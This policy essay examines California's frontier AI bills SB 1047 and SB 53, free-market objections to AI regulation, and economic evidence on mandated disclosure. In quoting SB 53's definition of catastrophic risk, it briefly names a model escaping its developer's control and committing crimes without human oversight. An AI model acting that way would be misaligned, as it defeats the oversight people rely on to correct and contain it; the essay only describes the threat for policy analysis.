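# Transparency and disclosure rules for frontier AI, and whether free-market critics accept them

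## The two California bills and the free-market objection to AI rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI developers are the companies that train them. Few companies do this, because training takes enormous amounts of computing power and money. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. State legislators have argued since 2024 over what these companies owe the public, and the two bills at the centre of the argument are from California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 (2024), which would have regulated how developers behave, but signed SB 53 (2025), which mostly requires them to publish and report information. Some advocates of AI safety rules believe that supporters of free markets can accept a law like SB 53. Whether these advocates are right depends a good deal on what free-market supporters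 dislike about AI rules.

### Catastrophic risk, and what companies already published

Both bills concern a narrow class of harm. SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Job losses, biased lending and copyright disputes fall outside this definition.

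Experts disagree about how likely such incidents are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew on an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to separate harms with established evidence, such as scams and faked intimate images, from harms whose evidence was unclear but growing. The second group included biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. In mid-2025 some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months. Bengio's group said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may turn out useless or unnecessary, but waiting may let the damage happen first.

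Developers had started writing down their own precautions before any legislature required it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, the first company safety policy appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve policies were public. A typical policy names capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and says how the company will test for them and what it will do if a model crosses one. All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Developers also tend to release a new model with a "model card" or "system card", a document covering its technical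 details, test scores and safety testing. But Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) pointed out in *The State of State AI Law* that companies were inconsistent about when they published these cards, what they included, and whether they published them at all.

The quality of this voluntary material is mixed at best. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria and found many commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research on earlier voluntary promises in which companies did best on watermarking and similar measures, and worst on securing model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model. California's legislators relied on this unevenness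 when they wrote SB 53. In the bill's findings, they credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but complained that not all reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

If the leading companies already publish most of what a law would demand, a believer in markets could accept the law because it requires little more of them, but could also fairly ask why anyone needs it.

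### What free-market critics object to

Free-market critics are the people and organisations that oppose most AI regulation on grounds of economic liberty, competition or innovation. Some are libertarian, some are conservative, and some are neither. They have four main complaints about AI rules in general, and a disclosure law addresses some of them much better than others.

The oldest objection is about permission. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, contrasted two defaults in a 2023 paper. Under "permissionless innovation", people may build and sell new things unless someone shows a harm. Under the "precautionary principle", they must first show that the new thing is safe, which in R Street's phrase treats the inventor as guilty until proven innocent. A licence is the plainest example of the precautionary default, but critics apply the label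 more widely. In June 2024 a coalition of think tanks and policy groups told California's legislators that SB 1047, as then drafted, would make developers guarantee against misuse of a model before they began to train it (International Center for Law & Economics, *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter*, 2024). Such critics generally want laws that apply after harm has occurred. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", argued in September 2026 that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

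Critics also object that the harms are hypothetical. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, complained that SB 1047 required developers to "gaze into a crystal ball". Sacks said of public fear of AI, in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic." The objection was already weaker by mid-2025 than a year earlier, because some of the evidence now came from developers. Bommasani and colleagues quoted OpenAI's statement of April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. They also noted that Anthropic had added safeguards to a model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. They argued that thin evidence is a reason to gather more, and so a reason for disclosure and incident reporting. A critic can reject a ban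 for lack of proof without answering this argument for disclosure.

Free-market critics argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, so rules end up protecting large incumbents. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave the best-known version of this argument in 2023, using an analogy to Prohibition. As Fortune (2023) recounted it, sincere "Baptists" wanted alcohol banned because they thought it wicked, and "Bootleggers" wanted the ban because they would sell alcohol illegally. In his analogy, the Baptists of AI are the people who fear catastrophe, and the Bootleggers are the companies that stand to profit from regulation. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted his conclusion that the Bootleggers tend to win and get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel".

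The argument that AI rules protect large companies is weaker against a law that exempts small ones. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The coalition letter criticised that threshold too, on the ground that it penalised companies for the size of their investment, while a rival who trained a similar model for less six months later might not be covered. It is hard to see how the same threshold could both protect large companies and single them out. The concern that thresholds can change is harder to dismiss. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

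The critics' last objection is that state laws are multiplying. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, described the choice as one between 50 competing regimes and one federal baseline. The R Street Institute counted more than 1,200 AI-related state proposals in 2025, of which more than 180 passed. Most of these have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the count overstates the burden on frontier developers. But even one strict state law can have the effect critics describe, because a company that sells one product nationwide will usually build it to the strictest state's specification. California or New York then effectively sets the rule for everyone. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, made this case to a House subcommittee on behalf of R Street and asked Congress to pre-empt state laws, that is, to override them with federal law.

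California cannot fully meet this last objection by redrafting a bill, because the objection is to a state making the rule, even if free-market critics would accept its content.

### A mixed camp

The signatories of the 2024 coalition letter include R Street, the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, the Abundance Institute, the Center for Data Innovation and ALEC Action, an affiliate of a conservative network of state legislators. Analysts at the libertarian Cato Institute have taken a similar position. One of them, Juan Londono, has urged the Trump administration to keep its light touch and avoid rigid rules for a technology whose benefits nobody fully understands yet. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also lists advertisers, the state's chamber of commerce and a number of working researchers among the bill's opponents. Some of these opponents would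 not describe themselves as free-market advocates. Many opponents cared mainly about open models, which anyone can download and modify, and feared that no developer would release one if it were held responsible for what others did with it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. They predicted that regulating how models are developed, rather than how people misuse them, would hamper innovation. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. Under Andreessen's theory, these firms should have welcomed the bill. Their opposition doesn't refute the theory, since a Bootlegger can dislike a particular ban, but it shows that a company's position reveals little about anyone's principles. A developer that already publishes a safety policy loses little from a law that makes its rivals publish one. A venture firm with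 money in start-ups has its own reasons to worry about what a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* calls "Little Tech". Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* goes further, attributing the drive to block state AI laws to "conservative ideology, cash, and China".

The political right is also divided. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, described in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* a tension between conservatives who want national rules and populists who distrust pre-emption. In June 2025, Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, introduced a frontier AI bill that would require published safety protocols, whistleblower protections and annual audits. SB 53 as enacted does not require annual audits.

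### From veto to signature

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer call it the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It consisted largely of conduct rules, which govern what a developer must do or must not release, and it would have created a state board to oversee them. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review survey of the criticisms, divides them into doubts that the bill would have prevented the harms it aimed at and fears for innovation and competition. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

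Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave reasons that only partly overlap with the free-market case. He worried about curtailing innovation, but he also objected that the bill selected models by cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". That complaint is, if anything, an argument for regulating more companies. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. The veto is hard to read as a victory for permissionless innovation, because Newsom rejected two positions that are important to free-market critics. He agreed with Wiener that California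 could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

That same month Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to work out an alternative. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill. It centered on the principle of "trust but verify". The group reasoned that developers know more about their models than anyone else, so policy should have them publish how they assess and reduce risk. It also argued that outsiders must be able to check what developers publish, which requires independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The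 report cited tobacco and oil as warnings, because companies in both industries held damaging research that the public did not see, but it was careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. It presented transparency as a benefit to consumers and competition as well as to safety, while warning that transparency is often insufficient by itself.

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and in July 2025 he amended it to add publication and reporting duties along the lines of the report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the July draft a "light-touch approach" that set no particular standard for a developer's safety plans. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed that draft, and the California Chamber of Commerce, with a coalition of technology trade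 groups, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, the working group's three leaders said that the law "moves us towards" their principles. "Towards" seems accurate, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not oblige them to use any. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin.

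The pattern extended beyond California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most heavily regulatory proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

### Four degrees of acceptance

SB 53 comes close to a disclosure-only rule, which makes a company publish or report information and keep to what it published, but doesn't set the safety standard or require permission to release a product. Its defenders offer free-market critics two arguments for such a rule. The anti-fraud argument is that the law only punishes false statements and broken public promises, and that any working market needs such penalties. The consumer-information argument is that the law gives buyers, investors and the public facts that the market fails to provide.

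Of the four complaints, a disclosure-only rule best answers the one about permission, since developers may release what they like. It answers the complaints about hypothetical harms and cost tolerably well. It does nothing about the multiplication of state laws, and a second state with a slightly different form makes that problem worse. So there is reason to expect some critics to accept such a rule and others to keep objecting. The evidence has to show which critics accepted it and how far, and "accept" can mean at least four things here.

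1. A critic may prefer SB 53 to SB 1047. This is the cheapest kind of acceptance, because a person who would repeal both can still rank them.
2. A critic may endorse SB 53, that is, say publicly that it ought to be law. A trade group that moves from outright opposition to silence has not done this.
3. A legislator with free-market views may vote for it. A vote has legal consequences that an op-ed lacks, but legislators also vote for bills out of party loyalty, or because the bill will pass regardless.
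4. A critic may accept disclosure only in exchange for pre-emption. Eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, Thierer asked Congress to override state regulation of frontier models and suggested that lawmakers could at the same time consider "light-touch" federal rules, among them "new transparency requirements". Someone who holds that view could support much of what SB 53 contains and still want SB 53 struck from the books.

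## The economic case for disclosure rules, and what older disclosure laws achieved

The anti-fraud argument and the consumer-information argument tend to appear together, but they support different laws. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) distinguishes laws that forbid sellers to lie from laws that require them to disclose particular things. The anti-fraud argument supports laws against lying, while the case for compulsory disclosure needs the consumer-information argument or something like it. Few free-market advocates object to punishing fraud, but economists have argued for decades about whether compulsory disclosure does any good. The United States has had compulsory disclosure laws since 1906.

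### The anti-fraud argument

Applied to frontier AI, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Markets work only if people can rely on what sellers tell them.
2. A developer that publishes a safety policy invites customers, investors and the public to rely on it.
3. If the developer then breaks the policy and hides the fact, it deceives those people.
4. The state may punish deception without deciding how anyone should run a business.
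5. So the state may punish a developer for breaking its published safety policy, and this adds no duty of conduct beyond those the developer chose for itself.

The premise about reliance has good support in economics. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, argued that dishonesty costs more than what cheated buyers lose, because dishonest sellers also drive honest ones out of business. Libertarians usually doubt that the state has to punish dishonesty. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, contrasted a legal tradition in which exchange is impossible without an outside enforcer with the economists' view that a firm with a valuable reputation will keep its word anyway. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, although franchised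 branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Kitchens still became cleaner when the county made inspection grades public.

The AI developer Anthropic proposed in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that the law expressly forbid developers from misstating whether they are following their own frameworks. SB 53 bans false statements of this kind.

The argument is weakest where it claims that the developer chose its own duties. A company that publishes a safety policy voluntarily does choose them, but under a law that makes every large developer publish one, the state first demands a promise and then punishes the company for breaking it. A libertarian can fairly call this a duty of conduct imposed in two steps. The defender's best reply is that the developer still writes the promise and can make it modest. But modest promises weaken the law because they are hard to break,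 as are vague ones of the kind that Stelling and colleagues found.

A law that only punished broken promises would make matters worse, because a developer's safest legal course would be to publish nothing. The anti-fraud argument therefore justifies banning lies about a safety policy, but not requiring developers to publish one.

### What deception law already covers

A critic who accepts the anti-fraud argument can still ask why it requires a new statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act already prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims, and claims about health or safety, are material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant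 to deceive.

The closest precedent is the enforcement of privacy policies. No general federal law requires American companies to publish one, but since the late 1990s the FTC has brought deception cases against companies that broke the policies they published. A safety framework is a similar document. If a developer told business customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and then skipped the tests, the FTC would have a plausible case.

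California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits much of the same conduct. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. Federal securities law also protects investors by punishing material misstatements made in connection with the sale of shares, including shares in private companies.

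The critic has a point, but existing law leaves gaps. Deception law protects consumers, and a developer could argue that few of them read its safety framework or chose a product because of it. A company can also reserve the right to change its policy, then openly drop a commitment before breaking it. The FTC acts on half-truths but has generally not treated complete silence as deception. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In 2011 it settled with Facebook over broken privacy promises without a fine, and it could impose its $5 billion penalty in 2019 only because Facebook had violated the order from that settlement. Anthropic also argued that a specific ban would create a clear legal violation, which would let existing whistleblower protections apply.

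These reasons would justify a short statute to tidy up deception law, but not the publication and reporting duties that make up most of SB 53.

### The consumer-information argument

The economic case for disclosure rules is that buyers have trouble judging an AI model's safety without them. A business choosing between two models can compare their prices and try them on its own work, but it can't easily tell whether one developer tested for dangerous capabilities and the other did not. Buyers won't pay extra for safety they can't see, so a developer that spends months on testing bears a cost that its careless rival avoids. The careful developer then has to cut back on testing or lose business. A law requiring all developers to disclose their safety practices would let buyers reward the careful ones.

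This is an application of Akerlof's model of used cars. Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both would gain from a sale at a price in between. But only the owners know which cars are good. If the price is 1, owners sell only the cars worth less than 1 to them. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. At a lower price, the better cars leave the market and the problem recurs. Whatever the price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2 and are worth only three-quarters of p to buyers, so no cars are sold.

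Akerlof thought government intervention might leave everyone better off "in some cases", but that private institutions might also arise to address the problem. Free-market economists soon replied with a more ambitious argument.

### Why silence can be bad news

One argument against disclosure laws is that good sellers will disclose without them. Grossman imagined a seller with a sealed box of between zero and a hundred apples. The seller cannot lie but may say as little as he likes. If he says that the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore never gains by saying less than he knows, even if he is a monopolist. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold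 facts but not invent them. The buyer does best to be extremely sceptical, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Economists call this result "unravelling".

In a hypothetical example, five AI developers sell models that differ only in safety. If customers knew how safe each model was, they would pay a safety premium of $100 a month per user for A's model, $80 for B's, $60 for C's, $40 for D's and $20 for E's. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Customers know the five figures but not which developer has which, so they pay each developer that doesn't disclose its figure the average premium for all the developers that don't.

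| Developers still silent | Premium a silent developer gets | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $60 | A and B |
| C, D, E | $40 | C |
| D, E | $30 | D |
| E | $20 | Nobody |

A and B disclose because they are worth more than $60. That lowers the average for the rest to $40, which undervalues C, so C discloses too, and so on until only E is silent. Customers can then infer E's value from its silence, without any law requiring disclosure. Grossman concluded that where disclosure costs nothing, the government has no role in encouraging it. He thought a broad disclosure law could do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits over omissions will publish far too much, making the important facts hard to find.

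The unravelling result holds only if sellers can't get away with lying. Milgrom said this might be true because the buyer can check or because truth-in-advertising laws exist. A critic who relies on unravelling to reject compulsory disclosure therefore accepts most of the anti-fraud argument.

### Where the result fails for frontier AI

*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists the assumptions behind unravelling. Quality must have one clear dimension. Sellers must know their own quality and be able to disclose it free of charge. Buyers must be alike, value every improvement, and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. Frontier AI violates several of these assumptions, though not all of the violations favour a disclosure law.

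The cost of disclosure can keep some developers silent. Suppose proving its figure costs each developer the equivalent of $15 a month per user. A, B and C still disclose. D would keep $25 of its $40 if it disclosed, but gets $30 if it stays silent, because customers can't tell it from E, the other silent developer, and pay each of them $30. The two least safe developers therefore don't disclose. But if cost is the only obstacle, as Dranove and Jin noted from earlier work by Boyan Jovanovic, forcing everyone to disclose is wasteful, because the information is worth less than it costs to provide. Grossman warned readers to treat his own conclusion "with extreme caution" where disclosure is costly.

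Verification is a more serious problem than expense. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. An AI developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate is much closer to the doctor's boast. Outsiders cannot easily test it, and if nobody can expose a false claim, careless developers will make it as readily as careful ones. Dranove and Jin described an example from the early web, where sites with a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, because TRUSTe did little checking.

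Buyers also have to notice when a developer stays silent. If they assume that a silent developer is average, D and E each collect $60 by saying nothing, and unravelling stops immediately. Milgrom studied a related case in which the buyer can absorb only a few of the many facts available, so the salesman reports the few most favourable ones and leaves out the rest. A system card can contain dozens of test results, so AI developers could easily do the same. Grossman accepted that a disclosure law may help where a product's qualities are so vague that a buyer does not know what to ask, and gave the example of hidden defects in a house.

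Developers are also uncertain about their own models. If some don't know how dangerous their models are, outsiders may be unable to tell a developer that is hiding bad results from one that never tested. A disclosure law could even encourage ignorance. Dranove and Jin gave the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. A rule that requires developers to publish test results, but not to run tests, carries the same risk.

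The most important failure arises because catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, falls mainly on people who never bought the product. If the five developers' customers expect to bear only a twentieth of the harm, and so value safety at a twentieth of the earlier figures, the premiums fall to $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, with an average of $3. The safest developer then gains at most $2 by proving its safety. Any cost of proof above $2 keeps all five silent, including the $15 that silenced only two before.

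But this also weakens the consumer-information argument, which unravelling was meant to answer. If customers hardly care about a danger to strangers, telling them about it won't lead many of them to switch to safer models. The argument works for harms to the customer, such as a model leaking a company's files or deleting its data. For a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, the people who need the information are potential victims and those who can act on their behalf, including insurers, investors, journalists and legislators.

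Anthropic claimed that its proposed disclosure rules would let "the public and policymakers" tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones, and would give policymakers evidence on whether further regulation is warranted. That is a sensible reason for a disclosure law, but a free-market critic has some cause to be wary of it. Consumer information has traditionally appealed because buyers act on it so that the state doesn't have to, whereas this information is partly meant to help the state decide whether to act.

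### Do sellers disclose without a law?

Developers have published a good deal voluntarily, as the dozen company safety policies show. Evidence from older markets suggests that voluntary disclosure often falls well short of what the theory predicts, even where disclosure is cheap and believable.

Before federal law required nutrition labels, many makers of higher-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle. Dranove and Jin recounted that fat content varied widely among these unlabelled brands, and that the fattest lost significant sales once labels became compulsory. This suggests that shoppers had not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, published their quality scores through the industry's accreditation body. Some of the others had already been scored and then told the body to keep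 their results private, so the cost of scoring can't explain why they didn't publish.

In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, began offering restaurants hygiene grades that they could choose whether to publish. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the borderline ones. The researchers favour the explanation that a very good restaurant can show confidence by not posting. If that is right, the best sellers may stay silent as well as the worst, and buyers cannot easily tell them apart.

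These cases weaken the claim that disclosure laws are redundant, but whether the laws improve anything is a separate question. Researchers have studied it most closely in the stock market.

### Securities disclosure

After the 1929 crash, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required companies that sold shares to the public to publish detailed financial information. George Stigler, a Chicago economist who later won the Nobel prize, published the first influential test of whether this helped investors, *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964). He compared large new issues of industrial shares from the 1920s, before the law, with those from around 1950, measuring how each group performed against the market in the five years after sale. Buyers did about equally badly in both periods. The later issues included fewer extreme winners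 and losers, but Stigler saw little sign that the law had improved the average. He thought that private contracts, backed by the possibility of a lawsuit, would protect investors more efficiently.

In *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), George Benston compared the many New York Stock Exchange companies that had published their sales figures before the 1934 Act required it with those that had not. If the required information was valuable, the share prices of the second group should have responded differently when the Act took effect, but he found no measurable benefit.

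Free-market writers have relied on these two studies for half a century, but neither is conclusive. The 1920s and the 1950s differed in many ways besides securities law, and Benston's companies all came under the Act together. Edmund Kitch, a University of Virginia law professor sympathetic to the free-market side, called the early research on the 1933 and 1934 laws inconclusive because almost every share went from unregulated to regulated, so researchers had no proper comparison group.

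Until 1964, US companies whose shares traded "over the counter", outside the big exchanges, were exempt from some or all of the disclosure rules. Congress then extended the rules to the larger of these companies. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) collected share prices for 1,196 over-the-counter securities from old issues of the financial weekly *Barron's* and compared them with 1,915 exchange-listed companies that were already subject to the rules. The group of most interest was 240 companies that had previously disclosed nothing to the regulator and now faced four new requirements: registration, regular financial reports, detailed statements to shareholders before votes, and reports of insiders' holdings and trades.

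The shares of those 240 companies beat similar listed shares by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent, depending on the statistical model, between January 1963, when the reform was under discussion, and November 1965, when most companies had complied. Their shareholders gained between $3.2 billion and $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars. The companies' profits and sales also grew faster than those of the comparison group. The gap in share performance stopped growing in the 58 weeks after November 1965, when the market learned almost nothing new about the law, as one would expect if the law had caused the gap.

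This is the best single piece of evidence that a disclosure mandate can create value, but two of the five main estimates fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Companies that already published financial reports, and only had to start following the rules on voting and insiders, showed gains too small to distinguish from chance. Greenstone and colleagues also could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of the companies' managers, who may have lost perks and easy profits. If all of it did, the law transferred wealth from managers to shareholders without increasing the total.

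The Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* published a condensed version of the study with a comment from Kitch. He accepted the result but asked why disclosure had to be compulsory if it raised a company's value. He observed that American companies often become more valuable by incorporating in Delaware, yet nobody proposes requiring it. He pointed to the legal scholar Roberta Romano's proposal to let shareholders decide whether their company complies. Greenstone and colleagues replied that insiders who profit from secrecy would manipulate such a choice, and that scattered shareholders would struggle to organise against them. They added that one company's disclosures help investors value other companies, so each company left to itself will disclose too little.

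That last reply applies well to frontier AI, where one developer's account of a near miss could help every other developer avoid it. Kitch's question also applies. A critic could support a scheme in which developers opt in to disclosure and face penalties only if they then lie.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed result

The most famous success for disclosure comes from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants post their inspection results as letter grades in their windows, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records and tax data for 13,544 restaurants with hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the grade cards raised hygiene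 scores by about 5 per cent. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 per cent more than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent.

In cities in the county that were slow to adopt the rule, restaurants received a card but could choose whether to show it, and their hygiene improved nearly as much. A free-market reader might conclude that a standard format matters more than compulsion, although Jin and Leslie cautioned that these restaurants probably expected the rule to reach them soon.

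The hospital result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with better data, and the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before the cards, and illness there would have fallen anyway as the outbreak faded. In reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original finding but conceded that the decline was clear only in comparison with central and northern California. It was statistically insignificant in comparison with the rest of southern California, which had suffered the same outbreak. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the outbreak had peaked in 1994, a year before Jin and Leslie's data began. Adding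 two earlier years of data removed any sign of an effect.

The critics have the stronger argument. They dispute only the effect on hospital admissions, so the findings on revenue stand. But if illness did not fall, higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, since inspectors may have marked more generously once a bad grade could drive customers away. The 20 per cent figure probably reflects a fading epidemic, so it is weak evidence for an AI disclosure law.

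### Water, pollution and hospitals

Dranove and Jin reviewed several other cases, in which disclosure had mixed results. In Massachusetts, a 1996 change to federal law made larger water suppliers mail an annual report on contaminants to every customer. Those suppliers cut total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. In India, published environmental ratings of large pulp and paper plants led the dirtiest plants to reduce their pollution significantly, while the cleaner ones barely changed. Plants in wealthier areas responded more.

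Disclosure in health care led to a good deal of gaming. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, hospitals became choosier about which patients they operated on, since a very sick patient's death could raise their published rate. When a federal program published some measures of nursing home quality, those measures barely improved, while others that it collected but didn't publish got worse.

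Developers could respond in similar ways. They might run the tests their models are likely to pass, or move staff from unreported problems to reported ones. Disclosure-only rules generally let each developer choose its own tests, which makes this easy to do.

### The case that mandated disclosure fails

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, American law professors, made the broadest attack on such laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They criticized laws that require an expert party, such as a lender or a hospital, to give ordinary people information for an unfamiliar and complicated decision. For such a law to work, they argued, legislators must identify the right information, companies must supply it in a usable form, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. Failure at any stage defeats the law, and they thought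 failure at the last was almost inevitable. They argued that most people don't want to study a mortgage form, that any one form is too long to absorb, and that people receive so many forms that they couldn't read them all even if each were short.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explained why legislators keep passing these laws. Disclosure costs the state little, looks like action, and offends almost nobody, because it fits both free-market principles and respect for individual choice. SB 53's defenders give a similar reason for expecting critics to accept it. If Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, a disclosure rule may be easy to accept mainly because it does so little, and it may use up the political will for something better. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* made a similar criticism of SB 53. It pointed out that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008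 and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity, and concluded that disclosure needs enforcement and performance standards behind it. Those examples prove less than they seem to, because a law can reduce a problem without ending it, and nutrition labels did reduce sales of the fattest salad dressings.

Other scholars accept that ordinary people ignore most disclosures but do not think this makes disclosure rules useless. Richard Craswell, a law professor at Stanford, distinguished disclosures that help a person make a choice from disclosures that push sellers to change the product. The second kind can succeed even if most buyers never read them. Oren Bar-Gill, of Harvard, argued for simple disclosures for consumers and detailed ones for experts and other intermediaries. Some evidence suggests that intermediaries help. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the review site Yelp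 and the City of San Francisco to add the city's existing hygiene scores to restaurants' Yelp pages, where diners were already looking. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to the others, and a prominent alert for the lowest-scoring restaurants cut them by a further 9 per cent.

The replies seem right for frontier AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is mainly about laypeople, and it is much weaker against documents written for specialists, such as safety frameworks, which almost nobody expects the public to read.

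### Which of these cases resemble frontier AI

Restaurant grades, the best-known example of disclosure, are among the poorest guides to how disclosure rules would work for frontier AI. An inspector assigns a single letter, which diners see when choosing where to eat, and diners bear the risk of a bad choice. An AI developer writes its own safety framework, which is a long technical document, and the main danger is to people other than its customers. Health insurance scores are a poor guide for similar reasons, although they suggest that customers may respond little to disclosure. Dranove and Jin cited an estimate that published ratings led only 0.7 per cent of retired federal employees to change their plan.

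Securities disclosure is much closer to AI disclosure in who reads it. Few small investors read a company's annual report, but analysts do, and their trades move the share price for everybody. AI safety frameworks also have expert readers, including rival developers, academics and specialist journalists, but there is no price that responds quickly to what they find, at least while a developer's shares don't trade publicly. Auditors also sign annual financial reports, while SB 53 doesn't require an auditor's signature on safety frameworks.

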